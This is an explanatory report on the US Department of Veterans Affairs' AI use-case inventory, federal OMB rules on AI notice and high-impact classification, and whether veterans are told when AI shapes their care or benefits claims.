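# The VA's use of AI and what veterans are told about it

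## What Military Times reported and how the VA works

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans and pays disability compensation, pensions and other benefits to them and their families. Its staff do a growing share of this work with artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that drafts notes of medical appointments, helps to read scans, or fills in parts of claims forms. The department publishes an inventory of these uses, and the 2025 edition has 367 entries. In the summer of 2026, a news article drew wider attention to whether veterans are told when AI is used in their own care or claims.

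### The article of July 1, 2026

Oliverio (2026) wrote in Military Times, a news outlet for service members and veterans, that people who seek VA care or benefits may encounter AI "without realizing it." Her headline begins "VA uses hundreds of AI systems" and ends "Veterans may not know when they're involved."

Oliverio worked from the 2025 inventory, a January memorandum by the VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG, the department's independent internal watchdog), and interviews. Quinn Slaven, the VA's press secretary, spoke for the department. Jon Retzer, national legislative director of the membership organization Disabled American Veterans, spoke as an advocate. Military Times named four other veterans, two of whom had worked in VA health care, one as a nurse and one as a physician. Oliverio did not report how many people she interviewed or how she found them. Her reporting was not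 a survey or an audit, and nobody compared a set of appointments with the records to see which patients had heard about AI.

One veteran said a nurse had asked his permission before his doctor used AI for notes, and another said nobody had ever asked him. Veterans' experiences evidently differ, but two accounts can't establish how common each one is. Retzer, who assessed the system as a whole, called the inventory an important step but objected that it stays mostly at a high level and contains little about how the VA monitors its tools once they are running. He added that veterans may hear little about how AI shaped the paperwork behind a decision, even if a VA employee has the last word on it.

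Oliverio's statement that VA OIG's review of chat tools "remains ongoing" was out of date when the article appeared. (The chat tools are general-purpose AI assistants for staff, chiefly VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat.) The final report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), had come out on June 11, almost three weeks earlier, and Nextgov/FCW had covered it that month in *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The phrase probably came from the watchdog's preliminary memorandum of January 15, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses the same words. The VA's Under Secretary for Health had already accepted the final report's three recommendations, one of them only "in principle," and had set April 2027 as the target for guidance on using chat tools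 in clinical work, but the article leaves the impression that the VA had yet to respond.

### What the headline does and does not claim

A hurried reader could conclude from the headline that the VA uses hundreds of AI systems, that it does not tell veterans about them, and that veterans do not know about them. Each claim needs different evidence.

The inventory only partly shows how many AI systems the VA has in use. Each entry is a use case, meaning one purpose for which the VA plans, tests, uses or has retired AI, and more than one entry can rely on the same product. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the VA had deployed 138 of the 367 and was piloting another 21. It was still developing or acquiring the rest, or had dropped them. "Hundreds" is therefore accurate for entries but generous for systems in use. An earlier article by the same reporter, *VA inventory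 report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026), went further and described all 367 as operating.

Whether the VA tells veterans about its use of AI depends on what its staff do. An investigator would have to collect the instructions, scripts and letters for each use, then check a sample of appointments or claims in which AI played a part. The sample must be limited to those cases because a veteran whom nobody has asked about AI note-taking may simply have a doctor who does not use it. A single veteran whom a nurse did ask is enough to refute the idea that the VA tells nobody, but does not show that nurses ask everybody.

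Finding out what veterans know would take a fairly demanding survey. The researchers would need to question a representative sample soon after an appointment or a decision, and compare the answers with a record of the tools that staff had used. Counting notices would not be enough, because veterans can be told about a tool without understanding it, and can learn about one without being asked about it at an appointment. Markus Williams, the Navy veteran whom the nurse asked, told Military Times that he still did not really know how the AI worked in his visit. Tim King, an Army veteran, said that no one had asked him at an appointment, but he knew about the note-taking tool from a "big email." The wording of the questions would also matter, since some of the veterans distinguished between AI and automation and others did not.

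Oliverio's wording, "may not know," is weaker than "do not know" and much weaker than "are not told." A handful of interviews is enough to support it, but would not have been enough to support a headline saying that the VA keeps veterans uninformed.

### What the VA does and who oversees it

VA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) gives the department's budget as $441 billion for fiscal year 2026, with about 450,000 employees and an estimated 18 million veterans served. The department has three administrations. The National Cemetery Administration handles burials and memorials, and nearly everything that matters for AI and veterans happens in the other two.

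The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides medical care, describes itself on its page *About VHA* as the largest integrated health care system in the country, with 170 medical centers, 1,193 outpatient sites and more than 9.1 million enrolled veterans. Air Force Times reported in *VA to launch largest reorganization of health care system in 30 years* (2025) that the plan cuts the regional networks that support the medical centers from 18 to five. The reorganization was still under way in August, according to a letter from the New Mexico congressional delegation (2026). It is therefore changing the offices that would normally pass new instructions to hospitals, including any on what to tell patients about AI.

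The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) decides claims and pays benefits. Its programs include compensation, pensions, survivors' benefits, help with employment and education, home loan guaranties and life insurance, according to an archived federal page, *Veterans Benefits Administration*. The VA estimated that disability compensation alone would reach more than 7.4 million veterans in fiscal 2027, Defense News reported in *Trump's VA budget request tops $488 billion for fiscal 2027* (2026).

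The difference between VHA and VBA that most affects who learns what about AI is how each deals with people. A VHA patient meets with a nurse or doctor who can explain a tool and ask about it, so that conversation is the obvious time to tell the patient, although software that reads an image or scores a record may run when the patient isn't there. A VBA claimant deals mostly with a file and a letter, so the decision letter is the obvious place to tell the claimant. VA OIG explains in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) that federal law requires the letter to state, among other things, the issues decided, the evidence considered and any findings in the claimant's favor.

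When VA OIG conducted its review, nobody at the VA had full control over which AI tools reached hospitals and clinics. Two small teams coordinated AI for health care in 2025: the National AI Institute inside VHA and the Chief AI Officer's team in the department's technology office. VA OIG found no formal governance relationship between them. VHA program offices and field staff could also develop or acquire AI without formal approval from either team. As a result, veterans at different hospitals might well encounter different tools and receive different explanations of them, or no explanation at all.

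Four bodies wholly or partly outside the VA's chain of command oversee the department. VA OIG is part of the department but works independently of its management under the Inspector General Act of 1978, and a 1988 law specifically charges it with monitoring the quality of VHA's medical care. It audits and inspects programs and recommends changes, but it does not run the programs, and VA leaders sometimes accept a recommendation only in part.

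The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In testimony to a House subcommittee, GAO (2025) reported that the VA had identified difficulty complying with federal AI policies and shortages of money, technical resources and skilled staff. GAO has published a framework of good practice for agencies that use AI, which its officials summarized to Military Times as "Show me, don't just tell me."

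Congress writes the laws, approves the budget and holds hearings, but it depends on what the department reports to it. The PACT Act of 2022, a law on toxic exposure in military service, required the VA to send Congress a plan for modernizing VBA's technology and to explain how it would respect certain principles, including that claims should not be automated from end to end. VA OIG later found that the plan did not fully explain to Congress that software was already granting some survivors' claims with no human involvement.

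The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules on AI for federal agencies. The inventories date back to a December 2020 executive order, Nextgov/FCW reported in *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). An April 2025 OMB memorandum added the category of high-impact AI, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, health or safety. Agencies must identify such uses and apply safeguards to them. The VA put 215 of its entries in this category.

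### Fixed rules, machine learning and generative AI

When Military Times asked about AI in benefits, Slaven said that automation does exactly what its programmers tell it to do, "while AI can assess patterns from data." The distinction is sound, and examples from VA software make it easier to understand.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that people have written in advance. VBA has used it since May 2020 for claims by survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. The software scans documents such as the death certificate and the application, extracts data, and checks it against the rules. If the claim passes, the system produces the decision, the award and the letter, sometimes without any employee taking part. If the system cannot grant the claim, the case goes to a human processor. An auditor can read the rules and find a faulty one, but VA OIG points out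 that until someone does, the same error will recur in every case to which that rule applies.

In machine learning, developers give a program many past examples instead of writing the decisive rule themselves, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples well enough for use on new ones. The VA uses this method for the toxic exposure memos that claims processors must complete for certain disability claims. VA spokesman Pete Kasperowicz told Nextgov/FCW, in *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026), that each memo could take 30 to 60 minutes by hand and that machine learning now fills in parts of the draft. He added that the tool makes no decisions about claims. Its errors are harder to trace than those of a written rule because they may come from a pattern that held in the examples but not in the new case, rather than from an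 instruction someone can look up.

Generative AI is a type of machine learning that produces new text, images or other content. With VA GPT, a clinician pastes in clinical information and adds a prompt, such as a request to summarize a patient's care, and the tool writes a draft that the clinician can copy into the medical record. VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine, but VA OIG rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than find existing pages. The draft can read smoothly and still leave out a symptom or include one the patient never had.

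The VA's 2025 AI inventory lists Automated Decision Support, the software that gathers and presents evidence for disability claims processors, and describes it as using machine learning to retrieve information, Nextgov/FCW reported. Slaven, however, said that "AI" is not an interchangeable term for Automated Decision Support. Both statements could be true if the software uses machine learning to find documents and fixed rules for the rest, and large systems often combine the two. An interviewee told WFDD (2026), a public radio station in North Carolina, that some of the VA's claims tools are technically AI and some are not. The label may matter less to claimants than the result. VA employees told Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, that an automated tool for claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

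### Notice, consent and opt-out

People who say that veterans should be "told" about AI may mean several things. One is notice, which means telling a person that staff use or have used AI, but not asking for permission. A sentence in a decision letter would be notice. The public inventory is not notice in this sense, because it does not tell any particular veteran that AI played a part in their case. Retzer asked for notice when he said that veterans should expect clear notification wherever AI enters into decisions about their care or benefits.

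Consent means that someone explains what the tool does and asks permission before using it, and the tool stays off unless the patient agrees. Under an opt-out, the tool runs unless the patient refuses. The two can sound almost identical in an examination room, and the outcome differs only when the patient says nothing. An opt-out also depends on notice, since patients can't refuse a tool they don't know is there.

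Slaven's account of the Ambient AI Scribe, the VA's tool that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note, mixes opt-in and opt-out consent. He told Military Times that the provider will ask whether the veteran wants to use the scribe and explain how it works, which suggests opt-in. He then said that the provider will use it "if the veteran chooses not to opt out." The two rules differ when a veteran gives no clear answer, perhaps because they did not follow the explanation. The provider would use the scribe under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in rule. Such cases will become more common as the VA extends the scribe beyond its pilots, a plan that Robles (2026) described in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*.

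## How many AI systems the VA uses

Fewer than half of the 367 entries in the VA's 2025 inventory described AI that staff were using when the department compiled the list.

### Reading the 2025 inventory

Each year OMB gives federal agencies a questionnaire to complete for every AI use case. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to list uses that were at any of four stages, and MeriTalk reported how many VA entries were at each.

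| Stage | Meaning | VA entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The agency is developing or acquiring the AI | 136 |
| Pilot | The agency is trying it out on a limited scale | 21 |
| Deployed | The agency actively authorizes or uses it in its work | 138 |
| Retired | The agency listed it the year before and has since dropped it | 72 |

The VA's list of AI uses has 367 entries. Of these, 159 (about 43%) were live, meaning that staff were using them at least in a trial. The VA was still developing or acquiring another 136. It had retired the other 72, which are on the list only because OMB makes agencies report retired uses for one more year. GovCIO Media's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* nevertheless called all 367 "active use cases."

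The live entries vary widely in scale. One covers VA GPT, which had more than 95,000 users, and another covers a single model of ultrasound machine. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how many veterans come into contact with AI, but the entries do show where the VA uses it. Of the 159 live entries, 107 (about two-thirds) were for health and medical purposes.

The list also omits some uses of AI. OMB let agencies report 20 everyday uses of commercial AI as a group, such as summarizing a long report or drafting a document, unless a particular use was high-impact. Oliverio (2026) reported in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems* that more than 50,000 VA staff were using commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot Chat and Grammarly. Agencies can also leave out most research and withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but OMB does not let them withhold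 entries to avoid embarrassment.

Rule-based automation is a more important gap in the inventory for people who claim benefits. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) excluded it from the definition of AI, so the program that grants some survivors' claims without any employee taking part does not belong in the inventory. Survivors therefore can't use the inventory to find out whether a person decided their claim.

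### Why the list grew faster than the number in operation

The total has risen steeply since 2023, but the number of uses in operation hardly moved between the last two inventories.

| Inventory | All entries | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 or about 127 | 40 |
| 2024 | 227 or 229 | 130 |
| 2025 | 367 | 138 |

The first row needs some explanation. In *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), GAO's chief scientist, Thomas, told a House subcommittee that the VA had reported 40 use cases in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in 2025, which implies a ninefold increase in two years. But *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports that the 2024 inventory had 100 more entries than the 2023 one, which puts the earlier total at about 127. It also reports that Charles Worthington, then the VA's chief AI officer, said at a January 2024 hearing that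 40 uses were "in an operational phase." GAO's figure of 40 most likely covers only uses in operation, while its two later figures cover the whole inventory. If so, the inventory roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

The VA reported 227 entries for 2024, and OMB added two from VA OIG to reach the 229 in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). VA OIG has kept a separate inventory since then. VA OIG had no high-impact uses as of November 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

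Between 2024 and 2025 the VA's list grew by about 140 entries, but the number in operation grew by only eight. Most of the difference comes from what OMB tells agencies to count. Agencies add a project to the list when they start to develop or buy it, long before anyone uses it, and keep it there for a year after they drop it. The VA retired 72 of its 2024 entries, nearly a third, and these still count toward the 2025 total of 367. Without them, the list has 295 entries. If about 155 of those carried over from 2024, the VA must have added around 140 new ones.

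Many planned uses are never deployed. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) matched entries across all agencies' yearly files. Of 543 uses in pre-deployment in 2024, agencies had deployed 75, or about one in seven, a year later. They had retired 128, and about half were still in pre-deployment. If the VA's 136 planned uses followed the same pattern, about 19 would be in operation a year later, though the VA may well do better or worse than other agencies.

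The VA's totals for 2024 and 2025 both include the Machine Algorithm for Report Surveillance, which was not listed as deployed in either year. The tool was meant to sort trouble reports about the VA's new electronic health record and find those that might affect patient safety. Nextgov/FCW reported that the VA listed it as "initiated" in 2024 and as retired in 2025.

The VA's use of AI may have grown even though the number of deployed uses was flat, because a hospital tool that spreads from ten sites to a hundred is still one entry. Worthington told MeriTalk in 2025 that the theme of the coming year would be to scale up the most promising uses, and growth of that kind would barely change the count. The VA may also remove the 72 retired entries from its next inventory, so the total could fall while veterans encounter more AI than before.

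### The 215 high-impact entries

The VA reported 215 of the 445 high-impact entries from all agencies, or 48%, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). In 2024, when the labels were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting," the VA reported 145 of 351, or 41%. News reports in early 2025 put the 2024 share at 64% because they used a total that OMB compiled before it counted 124 entries from the Department of Justice.

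The VA leads in rights- or safety-impacting uses partly because it runs hospitals. How strictly each agency applies the definition of those categories probably also affects the counts. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 271 uses in 2024, more than the VA, but put only four of them in those categories.

The 215 high-impact entries include tools at every stage, including pre-deployment, so not all of them are in use on veterans' cases. Neither the news reports nor Das and colleagues give the number deployed, but it must be between 94 and 138. Das and colleagues found 94 deployed high-impact VA entries with one particular answer missing, and the VA had 138 deployed entries of all kinds. At least 77 of the 215 were therefore pilots, plans or retired projects. Filtering the VA's rows in OMB's public data file by "development_stage" and "is_high_impact" gives the exact number deployed.

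Most of these tools probably serve medical purposes. In 2024 the vast majority of the VA's rights- and safety-impacting uses were in VHA, and a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that a large proportion of all the department's AI uses were medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. The 2025 high-impact entries also include a tool for summarizing clinical data, a voice bot for call centers, the VA.gov chatbot, a cybersecurity product that looks for unusual network behavior, and the software that fills in toxic exposure forms. The staff chat tools are not listed as high-impact, although clinicians use them.

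The VA does not always give similar products the same label. Das and colleagues compared the entries for two lines of ultrasound equipment, the Vivid iq and the Vivid E80/E90/E95. The VA had called both lines rights- and safety-impacting in 2024, and it described their output the same way in 2025. Yet it labeled only the Vivid iq high-impact in the 2025 inventory and gave no reason in either entry. There may be a good reason, such as a difference in how clinicians use the machines. But the label determines which questions the VA has to answer, so an unexplained change also removes information about safeguards.

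### The question about notice

In 2024 OMB asked agencies how they give "reasonable and timely notice regarding the use of AI" to people who interact with a service that relies on it. Agencies chose their answers from a list. OMB also asked whether people could "opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative," where that was practicable and lawful. Both questions applied only to rights- or safety-impacting uses, which accounted for 145 of the VA's entries.

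OMB dropped both from the 2025 questionnaire. It also stopped asking whether the AI could take a significant action without direct human involvement, and added questions about staff training and fail-safes.

| What OMB asked about the riskier uses | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How the agency notifies people | Yes | No |
| Whether people can opt out in favor of a human | Yes | No |
| Whether the AI can act without direct human involvement | Yes | No |
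| Whether people can appeal or contest an outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the agency has trained the staff who use the AI | No | Yes |
| Whether there is a fail-safe against significant harm | No | Yes |

The questions about safeguards also apply to a narrower group of uses. In 2025 they covered only high-impact uses that were fully deployed, so an agency didn't have to answer them for a pilot, even if patients took part. Pilots can be large. For example, GovCIO Media reported that about 4,000 VA staff were using the Ambient AI Scribe while the VA was still piloting it.

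The 2025 inventory does not show whether the VA notifies veterans about any given tool, because OMB had stopped asking. The missing answers are therefore not evidence that the VA has stopped notifying them. OMB's consolidated file for 2024 has a column for each question and includes whatever the VA entered for its 145 riskier uses. Das and colleagues do not break down the notice answers by agency, so a count for the VA would have to start from that file.

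Such a count would be useful, but it would show only which methods of notice the VA reported using. An official in Washington could truthfully select a method for a tool even if nurses at one hospital explain it to every patient and nurses at another never mention it. Finding that difference would require checking actual appointments or decision letters.

The next inventory will show whether OMB has restored the question. For 2025, agencies had to submit entries by December 22 and publish them by January 28, 2026. If the schedule stays the same, the 2026 inventory would appear in late January 2027. Agencies may revise their public lists in the meantime, so anyone who quotes a figure should give the date of the version it came from.

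### What the inventory can prove

OMB asks nine questions about safeguards for each deployed high-impact use, covering testing before deployment, an impact assessment, the potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals, and consultation with users and the public. Most are multiple choice, so a complete entry can show that the VA reports having assessed a tool, but not what the assessors found. The same limit applies to government-wide figures. For example, *AI in Action* (2024), a summary by the CIO Council, the federal body for agencies' chief information officers, reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of rights- or safety-impacting uses.

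At first the VA left many of the answers blank. In the April 2026 file that Das and colleagues used, 94 deployed high-impact VA entries had nothing under potential impacts, and none had an answer about staff training. The VA had stated whether its tools involve personally identifiable information for nearly all the 2024 entries that required it, but left that question blank for all 159 live entries in 2025.

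The VA disclosed less about the Care Assessment Needs score, a risk score for patients, in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it listed the data behind the score, including laboratory results, medications and social history, and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the factors in the model. It also stated that the score involved no personally identifiable information, which is hard to reconcile with that list. In 2025 it left all three answers blank, although Das and colleagues found no sign that the score itself had changed.

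The VA later filled in much of what was missing. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop using them, and FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* listed the VA among the agencies that had met the requirements. According to Das and colleagues, the VA completed its risk management answers for most uses after the deadline and moved the rest to categories that did not require such answers. By June 23, when Military Times described the inventory, several health care entries included explanations of how an inaccurate output could cause problems if nobody caught it.

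This update may explain why GAO considers the VA's 2025 inventory complete. In December 2023 GAO recommended that fifteen agencies, including the VA, add missing information to their inventories and bring the data into line with federal guidance. In July 2026 Thomas testified that the VA had carried out the recommendation by including all the required information in its 2025 inventory. That does not match the April file, but it could match a later version. Even a complete inventory can contain little information about how well the tools work.

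The entries vary widely in detail. For an AI-assisted colonoscopy device, the VA reported a 21% increase in the odds of finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. For the toxic exposure forms, it reported an accuracy rate of 98.12%. Military Times found that other entries gave only a basic description of the tool's purpose and the rules that applied to it.

GAO sums up its 2021 AI Accountability Framework as "Show me, don't just tell me." Because people can't always see what goes into an AI system or how it works, GAO wants agencies to keep records that an independent third party can check. An agency should be able to show who is responsible for a system, how it operates, whether its data are reliable, and how staff find and deal with its limitations. It should also track measures such as error rates and decide in advance what level would lead it to correct or retire the system.

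By that standard, the inventory mostly describes the VA's tools without providing the evidence needed to check those descriptions. An auditor could use it to choose which tools to examine, but would have to ask the VA for test results, monitoring logs and the names of the people responsible. Those records may not always exist. In 2024, OMB asked agencies whether documentation of each tool's performance and intended use was available for review, and only 17% of entries across government reported complete documentation. OMB also dropped that question in 2025.

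Chris Macinkowicz, deputy director of the National Veterans Service at the Veterans of Foreign Wars, a large veterans' organization, told Military Times that the VA should check whether its tools are still accurate after a month, six months and a year. The request is reasonable, because a tool that passed its tests can get worse when the supplier updates it or when hospitals start to use it on different kinds of patients. He also wanted people to check the tools' output.

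Slaven, the VA's press secretary, told Military Times that deployed "high-impact AI use cases are continuously monitored" and that the VA discontinues any use it cannot bring into compliance. The department also requires an impact assessment and a plan for reducing risks before a high-impact system goes into service.

The inventory can't confirm the first part of that answer, since OMB asks only whether a monitoring process exists. That process could be monthly accuracy checks against a clinician's judgment or an inbox for complaints. The inventory also gives no reasons for the 72 retirements, so it doesn't show whether the VA has discontinued a tool for breaking the rules. It's also unclear whether the VA still uses the tools it moved to other categories after the April deadline. If it retired them, Slaven's account is correct. If it kept using them under a lower-risk label, his promise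 of continuous monitoring wouldn't cover them, because it applies only to deployed high-impact uses. To answer these questions, the VA would have to publish dated accuracy results for each tool, the error rate at which it would act, and its reason for every retirement or change of category.

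## What federal rules require the VA to tell veterans

Since April 2025, OMB has not required the VA to tell individual patients or claimants about AI in their cases, except in some pilots. OMB's previous rules required this but were in full force for only about four months. The VA must still publish its AI inventory, and it can require more of its staff than OMB does. Older laws on consent and privacy also apply, though they were not written with AI in mind.

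### The public inventory

Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 first required agencies to list their uses of AI. Congress wrote the inventory into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act, so the requirement would remain even if a president revoked the order. Under OMB's current rules, agencies must update the list at least once a year and post a public version, where veterans can look up the VA's tools. The Department of Defense is exempt, so service members may find no such list for military hospitals.

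Auditors and Congress can use the inventory to press the VA. When a House subcommittee held a hearing on September 15, 2025, GAO reported that the VA had not acted on GAO's recommendation to update the inventory. Charles Worthington, then the VA's chief AI officer, was a witness at the hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). By July 2026, GAO considered the recommendation met.

A veteran can learn from the inventory that VA hospitals use the Care Assessment Needs score, but not whether her own doctor looked at her score before deciding on her treatment.

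### Notice under the 2024 rules

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) set out the first government-wide duty to tell individuals about AI. The memorandum, M-24-10, came from OMB's director at the time and applied to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people. Three of its clauses dealt with notice or refusal.

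The broadest clause covered both kinds of AI. It required agencies to describe each use in plain language in the inventory, as notice to the public. If people interacted with a service that relied on the AI and were likely to be affected by it, agencies also had to give them "reasonable and timely notice about the use of the AI" and a direct way to reach the documentation. Where feasible, agencies had to give this notice before the AI took an action that significantly affected those people. A clinic using a note-taking tool in this category would have had to tell patients about it even if the tool made no errors.

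A second clause, which covered only rights-impacting AI, required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information about the right to appeal. Young accepted that agencies might be unable to explain exactly how a machine learning system had reached its result. If they already had to explain a decision, she still expected them to describe the data behind it, the design of the AI and the process around it.

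Under the third clause, people could opt out of rights-impacting AI "in favor of a human alternative" where practicable. The opt-out had to be prominent and easy to use. It did not apply to AI used solely against fraud, so the VA would not have needed to offer it for the model that looks for suspicious changes to veterans' direct deposit details. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out if it would cause the agency undue hardship or if the human alternative would be less fair.

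Even when fully in effect, M-24-10 did not require agencies to ask permission before using AI. Its definition of AI excluded rule-based automation, as the current memo's does, so neither memo has required VBA to tell survivors that its software granted their claims. Both memos also state that they create no rights for the public, so a veteran could not have gone to court based on M-24-10 alone.

Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt these practices, and OMB could grant extensions of up to a year. OMB rescinded the memo on April 3, 2025, so the notice clauses would never have applied to an AI use with a full extension.

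### What the 2025 rules kept

OMB's new director, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced the two risk categories with a single one, high-impact AI. His memorandum, M-25-21, requires seven practices for it:

1. Test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment, have someone outside the development team review it, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk.
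3. Monitor the AI's performance and any harmful effects once it is in use.
4. Train and assess the staff who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate.

The list contains no duty to tell a person that AI was involved.

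| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people who deal with a service that uses AI | Required if the AI was likely to affect them | Only in exempt pilots, "when possible" |
| Telling people about an adverse decision involving AI | Required for rights-impacting AI | No equivalent |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Opt-in and opt-out in exempt pilots only, "when possible" |
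| Plain-language inventory entry | Required for both risk categories | No equivalent, though the inventory remains |
| Human review and appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Required for high-impact AI, when appropriate |

Individual notice remains only in the rules on pilots. An agency can exempt a pilot from the seven practices if it keeps the pilot limited in scale and duration, has its chief AI officer certify it, and applies the practices where practicable. The agency must also, when possible, let people who may interact with the AI opt in and out "with sufficient notice to make an informed decision." As a result, a patient in an exempt pilot has a stronger claim to be told about the tool than a patient who encounters the same tool after the VA has introduced it everywhere.

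The VA may not have needed this exemption for its best-known pilot, the Ambient AI Scribe. VA OIG found that the department treated the scribe as high-impact and applied the corresponding safeguards during the pilot. If the VA was following all seven practices, the exemption's notice condition did not apply. In that case, the promise that providers will explain the scribe and ask about it comes from the VA's own policy, which the VA could change without violating M-25-21.

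The right to appeal arguably implies a right to notice, because people can't contest an AI error they don't know about. This argument is weak for benefits, since a claimant can appeal a denial without knowing which software helped prepare the file, and M-25-21 allows agencies to rely on their existing appeals processes. It is stronger in health care, where a mistake in a clinical note may never produce a formal decision for the patient to challenge. Even there, M-25-21 requires a review for the people affected but doesn't say how they would find out they need one.

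M-25-21 describes AI risks as including cases where the people affected don't know how much AI influenced a decision, or reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible for it. The VA could treat either as a problem in an impact assessment and choose notice as the remedy, but the memo doesn't require it to.

### Which uses count as high-impact

The seven practices apply only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, privacy, access to important government services, or human health and safety.

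AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so it can qualify even if a person signs the final decision. But AI can also play a part in a medical or benefits decision without being a principal basis for it. A program that estimates a patient's risk of a disease probably meets the test if doctors act on the estimate, while one that puts documents in date order probably doesn't. Many of the VA's tools fall between these two examples, and officials have to use their judgment.

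OMB presumes that AI used for certain purposes is high-impact. In health care, these purposes include diagnosis, risk assessment, treatment and the medically relevant functions of medical devices. In benefits, they include deciding requests for critical benefits, determining continued eligibility and detecting fraud. If an official thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, they must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who gives the explanation to OMB on request. Under the earlier memo, M-24-10, the chief AI officer had to make that decision personally, based on a documented risk assessment, and report it to OMB within 30 days. Removing a tool from the category is now easier, but agencies must publish a summary of each determination.

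The VA had already worked out how to classify its tools under the old rules. *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Worthington, 2024) described a reference document with a representative set of uses and a written reason for each classification. Staff responsible for a tool would first fill in a short form, then OMB's questionnaire. If reviewers judged the tool rights- or safety-impacting, a further questionnaire would establish whether it met the requirements. Worthington expected the first year's reviews to be mostly manual.

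The VA did not classify the chat tools VA GPT and Copilot Chat as high-impact, so it did not apply the seven practices to them. VA OIG found that 56 of 135 prompts staff had shared with one another were for writing clinical notes, a task the scribe also performs. Under M-24-10, a similar classification would have determined whether the VA owed patients notice, but under M-25-21 patients would have no right to notice even if the VA reclassified the tools as high-impact.

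New VHA guidance might require clinicians to tell patients when they use AI chat tools. In reply to VA OIG, the Under Secretary for Health promised rules on the clinical use of these tools that would include "transparency mechanisms," but he did not define the phrase. It could mean labeling AI-written text for other clinicians or telling the patient.

### Waivers and the April 2026 deadline

A chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular tool, but must first find in writing that the practice would, on balance, leave people less safe or their rights less protected, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver or state that they have none.

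In September 2024, Worthington reported that the VA had issued no waivers under the old rules. Today there is no notice requirement, so the VA would not need a waiver to leave veterans uninformed.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document the seven practices. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and listed the VA as compliant, but it found that a few others appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

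Some agencies reduced their compliance work by reclassifying AI tools. FedScoop reported that the Department of Energy had classed two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, then reclassified both in its April inventory, which exempted them from the requirements. Das and colleagues found that the VA also moved some of its uses to categories with fewer questions. Reclassifying a tool can be correct, for instance when staff have stopped relying on it for decisions, but an agency can also do it to meet the deadline without making any tool safer.

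The VA's compliance also says nothing about notice. It could have completed all seven practices for every high-impact tool without telling a single patient.

### The VA's own commitments

The VA adopted a Trustworthy AI Framework in July 2023, before either OMB memo. Its six principles are that AI should be purposeful; effective and safe; secure and private; fair and equitable; transparent and explainable; and accountable and monitored. The transparency principle comes closest to a commitment to notify veterans, but it is so general that it gives a nurse or claims processor little guidance on what to tell them or when.

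Worthington's 2024 compliance plan set out offices and procedures for applying the principles. A governance council chaired by the deputy secretary would approve policies and settle disputes, and several regional health networks were setting up their own AI oversight groups. If a tool broke the rules, the VA would first try to fix it. If it could not, it would seek an extension, issue a waiver or remove the tool, after weighing the risks of removal. M-24-10 then required individual notice, but Worthington did not describe how staff would give it.

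The Department of Veterans Affairs' 2025 AI strategy, *Building the Future*, goes further in its aims. One of its five priorities is to increase veterans' trust through transparent governance. The VA commits to using AI in ways that are "understandable to the people we serve" and hopes that veterans will eventually have "trust and visibility into how VA uses AI."

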